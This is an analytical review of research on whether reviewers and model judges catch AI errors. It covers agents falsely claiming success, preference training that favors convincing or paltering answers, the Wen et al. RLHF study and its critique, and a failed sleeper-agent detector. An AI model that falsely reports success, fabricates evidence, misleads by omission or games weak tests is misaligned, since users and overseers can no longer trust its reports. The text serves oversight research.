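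At this rate, labeling 100,000 runs would take more than 78,000 hours. Short chat replies take much less time, but auditors of long agent runs have to read fewer of them, read them less carefully or use software. Sun and colleagues also found that failed runs were much longer than successful ones, so a reviewer who spends the same time on every run gives the failed ones less attention per step.

Their work is evidence of how much effort good labels take, but they did not test how many failures the annotators would have missed with less time. More time doesn't settle every case, because the annotators sometimes disagreed even after reading the whole record. The runs they disagreed on make up most of a separate set of 284 hard cases.

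### Skill, and the limits of expertise

In the programming experiment, participants who rated themselves as beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect, which suggests that knowing how to program mattered more than knowing the tool. Dissanayake and colleagues note that less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. One participant understood what the code should produce but not all of how it worked, and accepted it after running the tests.

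The advanced programmers still left about 43% of the silent defects in place. This figure is very rough, because the group had only seven people and the code was easy by professional standards. But it suggests that skilled reviewers can miss faults they would understand at once if someone pointed them out. For instance, fixing the fault with back-to-back classes only requires changing one comparison from "less than or equal to" to "less than."

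Expertise may also help reviewers less in catching AI mistakes than human ones. Reviewers learn where people tend to go wrong, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents will make errors that don't resemble people's. In their example, an agent builds a test of whether a model is secretly pursuing its own aims and names the file "scheming_test.py," which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so an experienced reviewer might not think to look for it.

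A mathematical proof has all its evidence on the page, but its errors can still be hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues list proving a result among the tasks with clear criteria, on which experts reliably agree. They also note, citing a 2025 paper by Feldman and Karbasi, that current models produce compelling but false proofs. Experts may agree that a step is invalid once they have found it, but finding it in a long proof can take considerable time and specialist knowledge.

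However, we can't infer how often mathematicians accept such proofs from the fact that models write them. To measure that, researchers would have to give experts an unlabeled mix of sound and flawed proofs and as much time as they normally spend on a review. Until someone measures this, false proofs are better evidence that AI can make errors look sound than that experts usually miss them.

A whole community of experts can share a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed must carry light. Physicists abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Skilled as they were, they needed a test that could settle the question, and an auditor may have to publish a rate long before anyone devises such a test.

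### Agents that falsely claim success

These problems occur together when an agent falsely reports that it has finished a task. Advani (2026) calls this false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. An airline agent might say that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686 when the airline's database contains no record of either. Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark that compares the final state of the database with what the task required. Agents failed in 1,730 of these conversations, and in 616 of those failures (36%) the agent claimed success in its last message.

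Advani identified these claims by searching for set phrases, such as "successfully" and "all set," in messages that did not also admit a failure. Human labels for 200 conversations agreed with this method 91.5% of the time.

Five language models then acted as judges, reading a sample of conversations and deciding whether the agent had completed the task. Advani scored them by AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No judge scored above 0.64 with any prompt. Supplying the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't raise the best score. The judges had what the agent's tools returned, so part of the problem seems to be that they didn't use the available evidence.

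The agent's own account may have distracted the judges. The score of the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's final message. Judges also gave higher completeness ratings to failures the agent had reported as successes than to failures it had admitted.

A much simpler program, trained on examples to recognize words and phrases that tend to accompany false success, did better, scoring about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. People who could review only 10% of conversations would see 72% of the false successes if they used this program's ranking, compared with 13% if they used the best judge's. About half of the conversations the program flagged would be false alarms. It also relied on vocabulary specific to each kind of business, and its score fell to about 0.67 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

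Advani reports a second test, on records of agents using simulated phone apps, in which the best judge scored 0.54. This is weaker evidence against the judges than it appears. The test compared false successes with failures that the agents had admitted, and the judges had to say whether the agent had completed the task. The agent had failed in both kinds of record, so the right answer was always "no", and a judge that gave it every time with the same confidence would have scored 0.5.

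The judges in both tests were language models, and people only checked labels, so the study's figures are not human miss rates. The study is more relevant to audits that use model graders in place of human reviewers. Sun and colleagues found a similar weakness in a larger comparison of 27 models, which accepted failed runs as successes far more often than they rejected successful ones. On the 284 hard cases, the best model was right less than 70% of the time and the average was 52%. The researchers considered only a few models accurate enough to trust, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but these cost too much to use on millions of runs.

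### Tasks with a cheap, decisive check

In the customer-service benchmark, a program found the failures that the judges missed by comparing the database with the required result. The agent's closing message does not affect that comparison, however confident it is. Decisive checks also help people, as they helped the programmers when a defect made the required checks fail. For faults of this kind, persuasive wording should matter very little, and the first two premises are both weak.

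Someone does have to run the check, though. Shaw and Nave's participants could have done so with simple arithmetic but usually didn't. The programmers had to, because they couldn't submit their work until it passed the checks.

Evaluators can sometimes design a task so that they know the answer in advance. If a coding task is impossible, any claim to have completed it is false, and nobody needs to inspect the code. Bowkis and colleagues cite an OpenAI test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task in 29% of samples. Such a test measures false claims well on impossible tasks, but most real tasks are possible, so the rate may be different in ordinary use.

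Checks might also discourage false claims. In the telecom tasks of the customer-service benchmark, where the simulated customer could independently verify the state of the system, false successes made up only 3% of failures. They made up 45% in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, where the customer had no such access. Advani treats this as an observation that needs further study, because telecom was the only domain where the customer could check, it had 15 false successes, and it also differed from the other domains in other respects.

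Auditors have decisive checks for only some of what they want to measure. Sun and colleagues point out that people have to write these checks for each task, so they cover a small number of curated tasks. Auditors also can't apply them to old recordings when the environment no longer exists. An auditor sampling last month's conversations may read that a refund went through but have no access to the customer's account. The checks can also be wrong. In a pilot study, even the best model judges disagreed with existing benchmarks' checks on about a quarter of desktop tasks, which could be due to an error by the judge, an error in the check or an ambiguous task.

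## How training on human approval can favor errors that reviewers miss

The third premise is that reviewers miss a growing share of errors as models improve. The usual argument for it starts from preference training, in which developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. People sometimes approve wrong answers, so this training also rewards some errors and favors the ones people approve most often.

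### Correctness, ratings and reward

Correctness, human rating and reward are easy to confuse. An answer's correctness is a fact about the answer, whether or not anyone knows it during training. The human rating is a reviewer's judgment of the answer, made with the evidence and time available. The reward is the reward model's prediction of that rating.

People often rate answers by comparing two and picking one. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people pick an answer depends on the difference between its score and the other's. An answer that leads by one point is picked about 73% of the time. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, then train the language model to earn higher scores from it. Correctness affects those scores only insofar as it affects what people choose.

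Suppose a model can give two wrong answers to the same question. Reviewers approve one 30% of the time, because its mistake is easy to see, and the other 60% of the time, because it comes with a convincing explanation. A reward model that predicts approval accurately will score the convincing answer higher, so training will favor it. Predicting approval more accurately wouldn't help, because the bias is in the ratings.

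Training also rewards correct answers, so the effect on errors depends on all three kinds of answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard idealized formula for the outcome of training, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × reward). Here β measures how strongly training favors high-reward answers. The table below applies this formula to an invented model, with the approval rate as the reward and β = 4.

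| Answer | Reviewers approve it | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 60.0% | 83.7% |
| Wrong, with an obvious mistake | 30% | 20.0% | 3.8% |
| Wrong, but convincing | 60% | 20.0% | 12.5% |

Training reduces this model's wrong answers from 40% to about 16% of all answers. But the share of wrong answers that are convincing rises from half to 77%, and the share that reviewers miss rises from 45% to 53%. Missed errors still fall from 18% of all answers to about 9%, because the model makes fewer errors overall.

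Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that, under the same formula, training makes a behavior more common exactly when the behavior is positively correlated with the weight e^(β × reward) among the original model's answers. They find a similar result for best-of-N, a method in which a system writes several answers and returns the one with the highest score. A type of answer that scores worse on average can still become more common under strong training if a few examples of it score extremely high, so a few very persuasive errors might matter more than many mediocre ones.

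Their paper is about sycophancy, and in their experiments rewards often favored agreeing with a user's false belief. Applying the theorem to missed errors is a fairly safe extension because the proof works for any behavior that someone could label in an answer.

### When the argument fails

Training on human approval favors convincing errors over obvious ones only if reviewers approve the convincing ones more often. If reviewers made mistakes at random, they would approve both kinds equally often, and training would not favor either. The experiments on assertive tone and supporting explanations suggest that reviewers do tend to err in favor of convincing answers.

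Ratings can also depend heavily on who gives them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two collections of human ratings and found that dropping the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This doesn't show which verdicts were right, and the judgments concerned values more than facts. Ghafouri and colleagues think ratings are probably sound for many tasks where one answer is clearly better.

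The argument fails most clearly where developers can reward correctness directly. If the reward comes from a proof checker or a good set of unit tests, a convincing explanation does not increase it. A model can still exploit a flawed test. Shapira and colleagues treat that as a fault in the test's specification, whereas a reward model that favors agreement may accurately reproduce its raters' preferences.

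The model's errors must also vary in how they look, because this kind of training can only favor answers the model sometimes gives. If the model almost always makes the same mistake in the same way before training, there is little to select from. Likewise, Shapira and colleagues show that preference training barely increases sycophancy in a model that is already confident of the right answer whatever the user believes. Real training may be less restricted, since a model can learn a persuasive style on one question and use it on another.

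The remaining condition is that correct answers don't earn reward more easily than wrong ones. When they do, as in the table, training mostly removes errors. When the truth is disappointing, training can increase errors instead. If reviewers approved the correct answer only 40% of the time, the share of wrong answers would rise from 40% to 49% by the same calculation. If the model couldn't find the correct answer, it could improve its reward only by making its wrong answers more convincing.

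This last condition therefore mainly determines whether errors become more or less common, while the third premise concerns which errors remain. Under the formula, the mix of wrong answers to a single question always shifts toward those with higher scores, but the mix across many questions also depends on which questions the model learns to answer correctly. If training happened to fix errors in the subjects where they were most convincing, reviewers might miss a smaller share of the remaining errors.

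### A shopping assistant trained on satisfaction

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when people rate an answer before they know how it turned out. In their main task, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products, such as televisions. The customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and wants the cheapest product that meets it. The customer has to ask the chatbot about each product's features, and the chatbot's list is missing some of them.

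The researchers measured satisfaction, rescaled it to run from −1 to 1, and separately scored how good the purchase was. Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, with less credit if a cheaper product would also have met the requirement.

The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons between chatbot conversations. The comparisons came from a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people. It played the customer, made the purchase and chose which of two stores' chatbots had given better service.

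When ratings were given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training while the value of the purchases fell. Llama-2-7B ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 and an average purchase value of −0.71. In one conversation, a simulated customer bought a $1,010 television after a model trained this way recommended it as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the model's list didn't give that television's resolution.

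The researchers then let the simulated customer find out whether the purchase met the requirement before giving a rating. Satisfaction was now 0.41 and purchase value was 0.18. For the same request, the model recommended a $1,438 television that did have 8K resolution.

The harm also occurred without a separate reward model. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on the recorded choices, and purchase value still fell to −0.51 with immediate ratings.

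Later feedback didn't remove every incentive to mislead. The simulated customer learned about the product they had bought but not about the others. In one case, the customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the model trained on later feedback said that only the $950 option had them, although a $770 option had them too. The customer got a suitable dishwasher and had no reason to complain. Like a reviewer, this customer could penalize only the faults that the evidence revealed.

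Real people interacted with the chatbots only after training. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants, and each went through one shopping scenario with prewritten replies from one of two Llama-3-8B models trained with DPO.

| Average result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
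| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase value (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that people who didn't yet know the outcome were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots, even though one led them to much worse purchases. Their ratings would have given developers little reason to choose either chatbot over the other, so we can't tell from this experiment whether real customers' ratings would have pushed training as far in the wrong direction as the simulated ratings did.

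The researchers checked the simulated customer against people in ten shopping scenarios, each judged by 30 participants. The simulated customer always preferred the same store as the majority of participants, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios are few compared with 10,000 training comparisons.

The shopping task was also unusually likely to support the selection argument, because customers couldn't check what the chatbot told them and the honest answer was often that the cheapest product wouldn't meet their needs. Many ordinary requests have neither feature. Training on the shopping task alone had smaller effects on other benchmarks. For instance, Llama-3-8B's accuracy at judging whether answers contained made-up information fell from 57% to 50%.

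### Misleading statements that need not be false

In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what the trained chatbots were doing. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech made without regard for whether it is true. The follow-up used the models that the first study had trained on immediate ratings, so the raters were again simulated. The two papers are therefore not independent tests of whether preference training has this effect.

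One experiment controlled the information the chatbot had about the cheapest product. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that this product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the chatbot's list said about the feature | Claimed it before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the chatbot's claim was much less informative about the product. Llama-2-7B changed similarly, and its rate of claiming absent features rose from 18.8% to 70.9%.

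The researchers also counted four kinds of misleading speech in the shopping task and in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios where assistants recommend products or give expert advice. The paper reports the increases after training as percentages, but they appear to be percentage points.

| Category | Meaning | Increase in the shopping task | Increase in the broader set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language with no useful content | 39.8 | 9.4 |
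| Paltering | True statements that mislead by leaving something out | 57.8 | 7.9 |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim | 26.8 | 9.9 |
| Unverified claims | Confident statements without evidence | 55.6 | 9.4 |

During the same training, the share of shopping responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48, to more than 80%. The paper doesn't make clear who gave these ratings, but the setup suggests they were simulated too.

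Paltering is probably the most relevant category for an auditor, because it misleads by omission, like the coding agent's report that left out a failed run. It was also the category most strongly associated with bad purchases after training. With the other three categories held constant, paltering was associated with a drop in purchase value of 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterward. In one example, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The trained chatbot promoted a $268 model as the cheapest that might qualify and praised its other features, without mentioning that the list didn't specify its filter. Before training, the chatbot had recommended a $302 model with a HEPA filter.

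The category counts are less reliable than the data on false claims about features. A language model, o3-mini, assigned the categories, and people only checked its work. When 1,200 participants labeled a sample themselves, they barely agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a measure where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The model matched the majority label 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the category.

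In a second check, 300 people read the model's reasoning before saying whether they agreed with it, and agreement rose to between 89% and 96%. The researchers acknowledge that seeing the reasoning probably influenced these people. The higher figures are therefore weak evidence that the labels were right, since people also side with wrong answers that come with an explanation.

Both papers show that training on uninformed approval can produce many more misleading statements, at least in small models with simulated raters. Neither measured how often an auditor would miss the resulting errors. The experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues tests human reviewers more directly, although later work disputes its result.

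### A null result on faking

Preference training may not increase every kind of deception. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studies models that pretend to comply with a harmful request by writing something that looks dangerous but is deliberately wrong or harmless. An appendix compares versions of several open models from before and after preference training with DPO. The comparison showed no consistent increase in faking after training, and if anything the earlier versions faked slightly more often.

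This result counts against the claim that preference training makes models dishonest in general, but it is less informative about errors that reviewers miss. The test gave each model a harmful request and explicitly asked it to choose between honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. Training could teach a model to refuse such requests, leaving it no reason to fake an answer, while still rewarding convincing mistakes on ordinary questions. Faking was also rare before and after training, and the comparison covered only a few models, so it could easily have missed a moderate change.

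If the selection argument is right, deception should increase only where raters prefer the deceptive answer to the alternatives. A stronger test would use questions with known answers and measure whether human reviewers miss a larger share of a model's errors after preference training than before it.

### Selection without an intention to deceive

The selection argument applies whether or not a model wants to mislead anyone. In the invented example, training makes the convincing wrong answer more common because it scores well, and this would happen even if the model had no representation of the reviewer.

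In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues asked shopping chatbots directly whether a product had a feature and treated the probability of "yes" as the model's belief. After training, the chatbots claimed features much more often, even when this probability was low. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had mostly become less committed to reporting the truth, not simply more confused about it. They acknowledge that such probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

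Liang and colleagues call this deception and attribute an "effective intent" to the models, meaning the outcomes that a model prioritizes in practice. This is weaker than showing that a model planned to deceive a customer, because training could select for a habit of claiming whatever feature the customer asks about without the model planning anything.

An auditor might find a plan to deceive in a model's chain of thought, but there may be no plan to find if the model has merely acquired a persuasive habit. An auditor who searches only for signs of intent could then mistake a false claim for an honest error. Comparing the claim with the information the model had would work in both cases.

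### Annotators, users and auditors

Developers may get the approval used in training from paid annotators, who compare answers under written instructions, or from ratings by the product's users. An annotator usually has no stake in the answer and never learns what came of it. A user knows what they needed and might eventually learn whether the answer helped, but may well rate it long before then.

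Liang and colleagues write in *RLHS* that, as far as they know, developers of shopping chatbots such as Amazon's Rufus train on users' satisfaction with the conversation rather than on whether the purchase worked out. Shapira and colleagues cite an account in which OpenAI attributed a decline in a model's behavior to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. These cases suggest that immediate user feedback can be a problem in practice, but they don't show that paid annotators would do better. Annotators can also be wrong in a consistent direction, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) starts from the premise that a reward model can absorb such a bias and training can amplify it.

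Neither study by Liang and colleagues compared annotators with users. The simulated raters had only a customer's limited information, but they compared outputs side by side, as developers often ask annotators to do. Practitioners' complaints that models oversell their work are consistent with training on either group's preferences, but they could have other causes.

Auditors are another separate group, and the third premise depends on how much they resemble the raters. Training favors errors that the raters approved. An auditor with the same evidence, time and skill will tend to miss the same errors, but one with better evidence might catch many of them. In the shopping task, the customer couldn't have spotted the false claim about 8K resolution without buying the television, but an auditor with the chatbot's product list could have done so in seconds.

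## The experiment on models misleading reviewers after preference training, and the dispute over it

Wen and colleagues tested the selection argument with human reviewers in a 2025 paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The reviewers' miss rates rose by 18 to 24 percentage points after the models were trained. Another group later found serious problems in how Wen and colleagues had trained the models, and the two groups disagree about what the experiment shows.

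Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether models become misleading when nobody intends it. In earlier experiments, researchers had told models to deceive people, trained them on bad behavior or given them rewards that were easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues call the result "intended sophistry." They reported finding the unintended kind under a standard training pipeline. The later dispute is mostly about whether the pipeline was standard.

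### Two tasks with a time limit

The reading task used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. Three to five readers with no time limit had determined the correct answers. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The model chose an option and wrote an argument for it. A reviewer could see the passage and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. Few people can read 4,000 words in three minutes, so reviewers probably had to search for the relevant parts.

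The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult algorithm problems with an average of 34 tests each. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test. Reviewers had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write their own tests and run the program, but the researchers disabled copying so that nobody could paste the code into ChatGPT.

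For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, a freelancing site. Most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, reviewed the programs. The researchers had started with 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programs, and dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including some who agreed with the model blindly. The remaining reviewers were probably more careful than typical crowdworkers.

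Reviewers rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" (50%) counted as rejection. The pay scheme discouraged that answer. In the programming task, "unsure" earned $2, while a label given at 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, so a reviewer lost nothing by guessing. An auditor who can refer a doubtful case to a colleague has less reason to guess.

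### Three substitutes for human approval

The researchers started with two small open models that are now several generations old, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. They first trained these to imitate existing arguments and reference programs, and the "before" figures below describe the models at this stage. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and learns to favor those that score well. Having people score every output would have cost too much, so they used three automatic substitutes for human scoring.

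| Set-up | What determined the reward |
|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | A reward model trained on 8,525 examples to imitate people's judgments of answers and arguments in the same kind of task |
| Reading, general reward | A reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies |
| Programming | Whether the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem |

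The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model for the programming task. Reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers based the reward on two easy tests that imitated this checking. The tests' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with reviewers' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different reviewers. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with reviewers' verdicts, so the two tests predicted a reviewer's verdict better than the program's actual correctness did.

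### Higher approval without better answers

The researchers sampled 250 questions for each set-up and had people judge the outputs from before and after training. Reviewers didn't know which model had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice.

| Set-up | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Overall error rate before | Overall error rate after | Increase in approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
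| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% | 9.4 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% | 14.3 |

In all three set-ups, reviewers approved more of the models' outputs after training, although correctness barely improved. A developer relying on these reviewers would have concluded that the models were getting better.

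In their abstract, Wen and colleagues write that the miss rate (which they call the false positive rate) "increases by 24.1%" on reading and 18.3% on programming. These figures are percentage points and come from the first and last rows of the table. In relative terms, the miss rates rose by about 59% and 62%.

The researchers calculated miss rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Questions in the reading task had only two options, so the model gave the same wrong answer both times, and reviewers saw the same mistake with a different argument. The increase in approvals therefore can't come from harder questions or from a change in which questions the model got wrong. More people probably accepted the mistakes because of the new arguments.

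The exact figures are less certain. Judging by the sampling method, each miss rate appears to be based on roughly 100 questions. The two reading set-ups also used the same starting model, but its miss rate was 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other, which gives some idea of how much the results depend on the questions and reviewers.

Under the task-specific reward, reviewers had an error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two options, which is worse than chance. Some of those errors were "unsure" responses to correct answers, which counted as mistakes. If correctness stayed about the same, the approval and error figures imply that roughly a third of the additional errors in this set-up were false alarms, while nearly all of those in the other two set-ups were misses.

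Reviewers also became more confident in some of their mistakes. After the model's preference training, they more often approved wrong answers in the reading task with 100% confidence. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly in approvals at 75% confidence, perhaps because reviewers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. Because of the pay scheme, the researchers caution against treating these ratings as true probabilities.

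### Checks on the reviewers

A few easily misled reviewers could have produced the increase, so the researchers compared each reviewer's error rate before and after the model was trained. On the reading task, the rate rose for 71% of reviewers under the task-specific reward and 76% under the general reward. In programming, it rose for 90%. The average increase was statistically significant in all three set-ups, but only just in programming (p = 0.049), which had ten reviewers.

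Reviewers also seemed to try at least as hard on the outputs from after training. In programming, they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes allowed both before and after training, so the study can't show how many more errors they would have caught with an extra ten minutes.

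In another check, the researchers trained the models with a reward for true correctness and had people review the outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the miss rate rose much less than it had when the rewards were substitutes for human approval. Reviewers of the reading task often chose "unsure," because this training hadn't rewarded the model for arguing well. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the increase in misses, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

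### How wrong outputs got past reviewers

In one reading question, the model chose the same wrong option before and after training, which was that redirecting funds to open-access journals would bring publishers more money. Before training, it gave a loose chain of reasons. Afterward, it supplied what looked like long quotations, including a claim that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the UK economy. Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated. The reviewer cited the statistics as the reason for approving the answer.

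Both versions of the model made up evidence, but before training the made-up evidence was sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. The earlier model also contradicted itself more often, for example by defending one option and then choosing the other. After training, the flaws in its reasoning were subtler. Some arguments quoted real passages selectively, which is hard to detect even for a reviewer who looks up the quotation, because the quoted words are in the text.

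In one programming example, reviewers judged two incorrect programs for the same problem, one from before training and one from after. The earlier program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests. It had a short, clearly separated function in which the reviewer could easily find the mistake, and the reviewer rejected it. The later program passed only 26.8% of the full set, but it relied on nested loops and passed every test that its reviewer wrote, and the reviewer approved it.

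Incorrect programs written after training had fewer separate functions and a more complicated structure, so reviewers relied more on running tests. These programs could pass all of the three to five tests a reviewer wrote, whereas incorrect programs from before training typically failed the first one. They also had fewer of the errors that reviewers looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

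Reviewers tested the programs, but their tests missed the faults, as with the silent defects in the coding-agent study. One reason in this experiment is that the model earned full reward for passing two easy tests, so training favored programs whose faults only harder tests would expose.

### A detector that stopped working

A detector that examines a model's internal activity might help reviewers. Researchers at Anthropic had tested one on a "sleeper agent," a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a particular trigger appears in its instructions. They reported that the detector separated the agent's incorrect programs from its correct ones with an AUROC of 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

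The method starts with two short exchanges, one in which an assistant says it is a helpful AI and one in which it says it isn't. It subtracts the model's internal activations for one exchange from those for the other to get a direction. The detector then scores a new output by how far the model's activations lie along that direction.

Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on their own model. They also trained a small neural network to make the detector stronger and searched over many settings, but even the best result was little better than guessing.

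A sleeper agent has two modes, and the detector may work by recognizing when the trigger has switched the model between them. A model that has only learned to write convincing wrong answers may have no second mode to detect. This is one possible explanation, and the failure of one kind of detector on small models doesn't show that every detector would fail. But it is good reason to doubt that success on deliberately corrupted models will carry over to ordinary errors.

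### Problems in the training code

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of the effect may come from bugs. They posted their critique on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 and later published it in the ICLR 2026 blog track. They had planned to extend the experiment. When they reran the training for the reading task with the general reward, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment.

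But they also noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues released chose B for 88.5% of questions. A model that picks the same letter whatever the question is clearly isn't using the story, so Chandna and colleagues went through the code to find out why.

The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. For about 86% to 88% of questions, it did not. This estimate depends on GPT-4o's judgment, although the model chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time when given the full story.

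This problem would have left accuracy little room to rise during training, however good the reward was. A model that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed on the rest would score only about 56%, unless the wording of the options gave the answer away.

The reward was also poor, because neither reward model was given any of the story when scoring answers. Each received only the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. Since the model in training usually couldn't work out the correct answer, and the reward model couldn't verify its answers, making the argument more convincing was almost the only way to earn a higher reward.

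Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper doesn't mention these choices, which is mostly true. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues list the reward model's inputs without the story. But they also leave the story out of the language model's inputs, even though that model received part of it, so a reader could easily have taken both omissions for shorthand. Nothing in the paper indicates that the stories were cut short.

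### After the repair

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the version of the reading task that used the general reward. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. To handle the longer text, they replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B. They also had the model reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

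They also tested the new model and instructions with both of the main bugs restored, so the stories were shortened and the reward model did not see them. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But even with these bugs, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

This second result is evidence against Chandna and colleagues' own claim that the original conflict between reward and accuracy came entirely from the missing story text. Accuracy did not decline when the text was missing again, so the older model or the original instructions must have contributed to the original decline. They acknowledge that they didn't test the changes to the model and instructions separately, and argue that the original result is fragile whichever one was responsible.

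They also use a stricter test than the original claim needs. They count training as having gone wrong if the reward rises and accuracy falls, but Wen and colleagues claimed only that approval rose while correctness barely improved. If the reward rose in the run with shortened stories while accuracy stayed near chance, that model might also have become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

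Chandna and colleagues measured whether the repaired model was right more often. They did not rerun the human study, so they did not measure whether people found the model's remaining wrong answers more convincing than before. The third premise is about that question, which only human reviewers could settle.

They also repaired only one of the three set-ups, because each run took eight high-end processors about three days and they had a small academic budget. They see no reason why the task-specific reward wouldn't have the same problems, since its reward model was never given the stories, even when it was being trained to imitate human judgments. That inference is reasonable, but they haven't tested it.

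### Programming is harder to dismiss

The bugs were milder in the programming task. The code cut off roughly 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited the model's answers to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit could have led the model to write dense code to fit, and that the missing text could have led it to add complexity to cover cases it couldn't see. Either would make the programs harder to read. But in the LessWrong version, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect.

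The critique therefore does the least damage to the programming result. That result also has the least to do with ordinary preference training, because the reward came from two easy tests instead of a reward model trained on people's choices. The researchers chose those tests to imitate a hurried reviewer. The result is decent evidence that a model trained against weak tests will produce code that passes weak tests, including new ones that a person writes on the spot. This matters in practice because many developers reward code for passing tests, but a fuller set of tests would leave less room for the problem.

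### The reply from Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong post that the flaws in their reward models were intentional, and compared the work to a "model organism," a system that researchers build with a known defect so they can study it. They still considered the deception of human reviewers unintended because they never prompted for it, trained on examples of it or explicitly rewarded it. They argued that using a reward that a model can exploit doesn't amount to asking for misbehavior, and that fooling a person was different enough from fooling the reward model to count as unintended.

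The researchers replied that truncation is common in popular training software. They agreed that leading AI companies may have enough computing power to train on long texts, but thought many other companies might not. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate realistic supervision, in which people with limited time can't check every answer against a long article.

The reply is right that hackable rewards are common and that training can produce deception without anyone intending it. It is less convincing on whether this pipeline was standard. A company short of computing power might cut off long texts, but it would have little reason to train a model on questions when the cuts had made nearly nine in ten unanswerable. Llama 2 could also have handled about eight times as much text as the code allowed. And a model organism with deliberate flaws is hard to reconcile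 with the original paper's description of "standard, innocuous practices."

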